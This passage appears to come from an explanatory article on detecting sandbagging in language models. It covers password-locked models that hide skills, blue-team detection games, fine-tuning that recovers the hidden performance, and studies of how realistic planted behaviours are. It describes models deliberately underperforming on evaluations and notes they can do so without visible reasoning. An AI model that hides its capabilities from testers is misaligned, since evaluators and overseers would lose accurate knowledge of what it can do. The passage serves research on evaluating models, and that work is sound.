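In a second phase, the blue team could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. But fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task did restore the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. The researchers confirmed this for the second model only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to try it on the one test where that model sandbagged.

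Benign models also sometimes improved after training. One gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, so the blue team still suspected it. This kind of improvement shows that the first score was not the best the model could reach, but doesn't show that the model was concealing anything.

A simple way to report such experiments is the share of the known skill that elicitation recovered:

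(score after elicitation − score before) / (score with password − score before)

If a model scores 20% before elicitation, 50% after it and 60% with the password, elicitation recovered three quarters of the hidden skill. On a computer security test, the password added 13 percentage points to the second sandbagging model's score and training added about 35, so the recovered share was about 2.7. A share above 1 means either that the password didn't bring out everything the model could do or that the training taught it something new.

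Training clearly taught some models a new way to win at noughts and crosses. After one demonstration, most of them won nearly every game, because the computer opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy the winning sequence. A tester who sees only the higher score might think the models already had this skill. But if a single example is enough, the difference between eliciting a skill and teaching it may not matter much for a safety decision, since people with few resources could provide one too.

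Training on one task was a poor way to check for hidden skills in another. The model that underperformed on many tests improved on most of them after training on one, but the model that underperformed only on the computer security test hardly improved on it after training on other tasks. This is a problem for evaluators who would rather train a model on harmless tasks than on dangerous ones.

### Whether planted skills resemble natural ones

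All these experiments used skills that researchers had hidden on purpose, and naturally hidden skills may behave differently. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password works as a simple switch, whereas a natural skill might depend on context in more complicated ways. Their models had also been trained in the skills before the researchers hid them, which may have made the skills easier to recover. In an experiment with very small models, those trained with the password rule from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it later.

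Taylor and colleagues think results from password-locked models could mislead in either direction. It may be easier to elicit hidden capabilities from these models than from models that underperform because of their own goals. Password-locked models may also be harder to detect, because a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to plan it in writing that a tester could read.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models that other researchers had trained to have known behaviours. In one set of 80, each model followed a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The quality of these models' ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's score, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues planted the same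 rules with a different training method and largely avoided this damage.

The damage was linked to how well auditing tools worked. In a second set, of 19 models, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of the original's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some training methods had the opposite problem and left traces in the models' internal activity that could make the planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Wang and colleagues listed 11 earlier studies of planted behaviours. All 11 measured the behaviour itself, but none fully reported the effect on conversation.

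Wang and colleagues studied tools for reading models' internals rather than elicitation methods, so their results don't show that password experiments have the same flaw. But the results are a reason to check that a model with a planted skill is otherwise normal, and to plant the skill in more than one way. If an elicitation method fails to recover a planted skill, researchers know it can miss skills that a model has. Recovering the skill is useful evidence for the method, which may still miss natural skills that are harder to bring out.

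Natural examples would help, though Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few. In a recent one, OpenAI found that two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model itself. Researchers could collect such cases and give the models, with their original settings, to testers who haven't seen the later scores. The share of the improvement that those testers found would measure how well they elicit skills that nobody planted. Even testers who found all of it could have missed something, because the later score is only the best anyone has reached so far.
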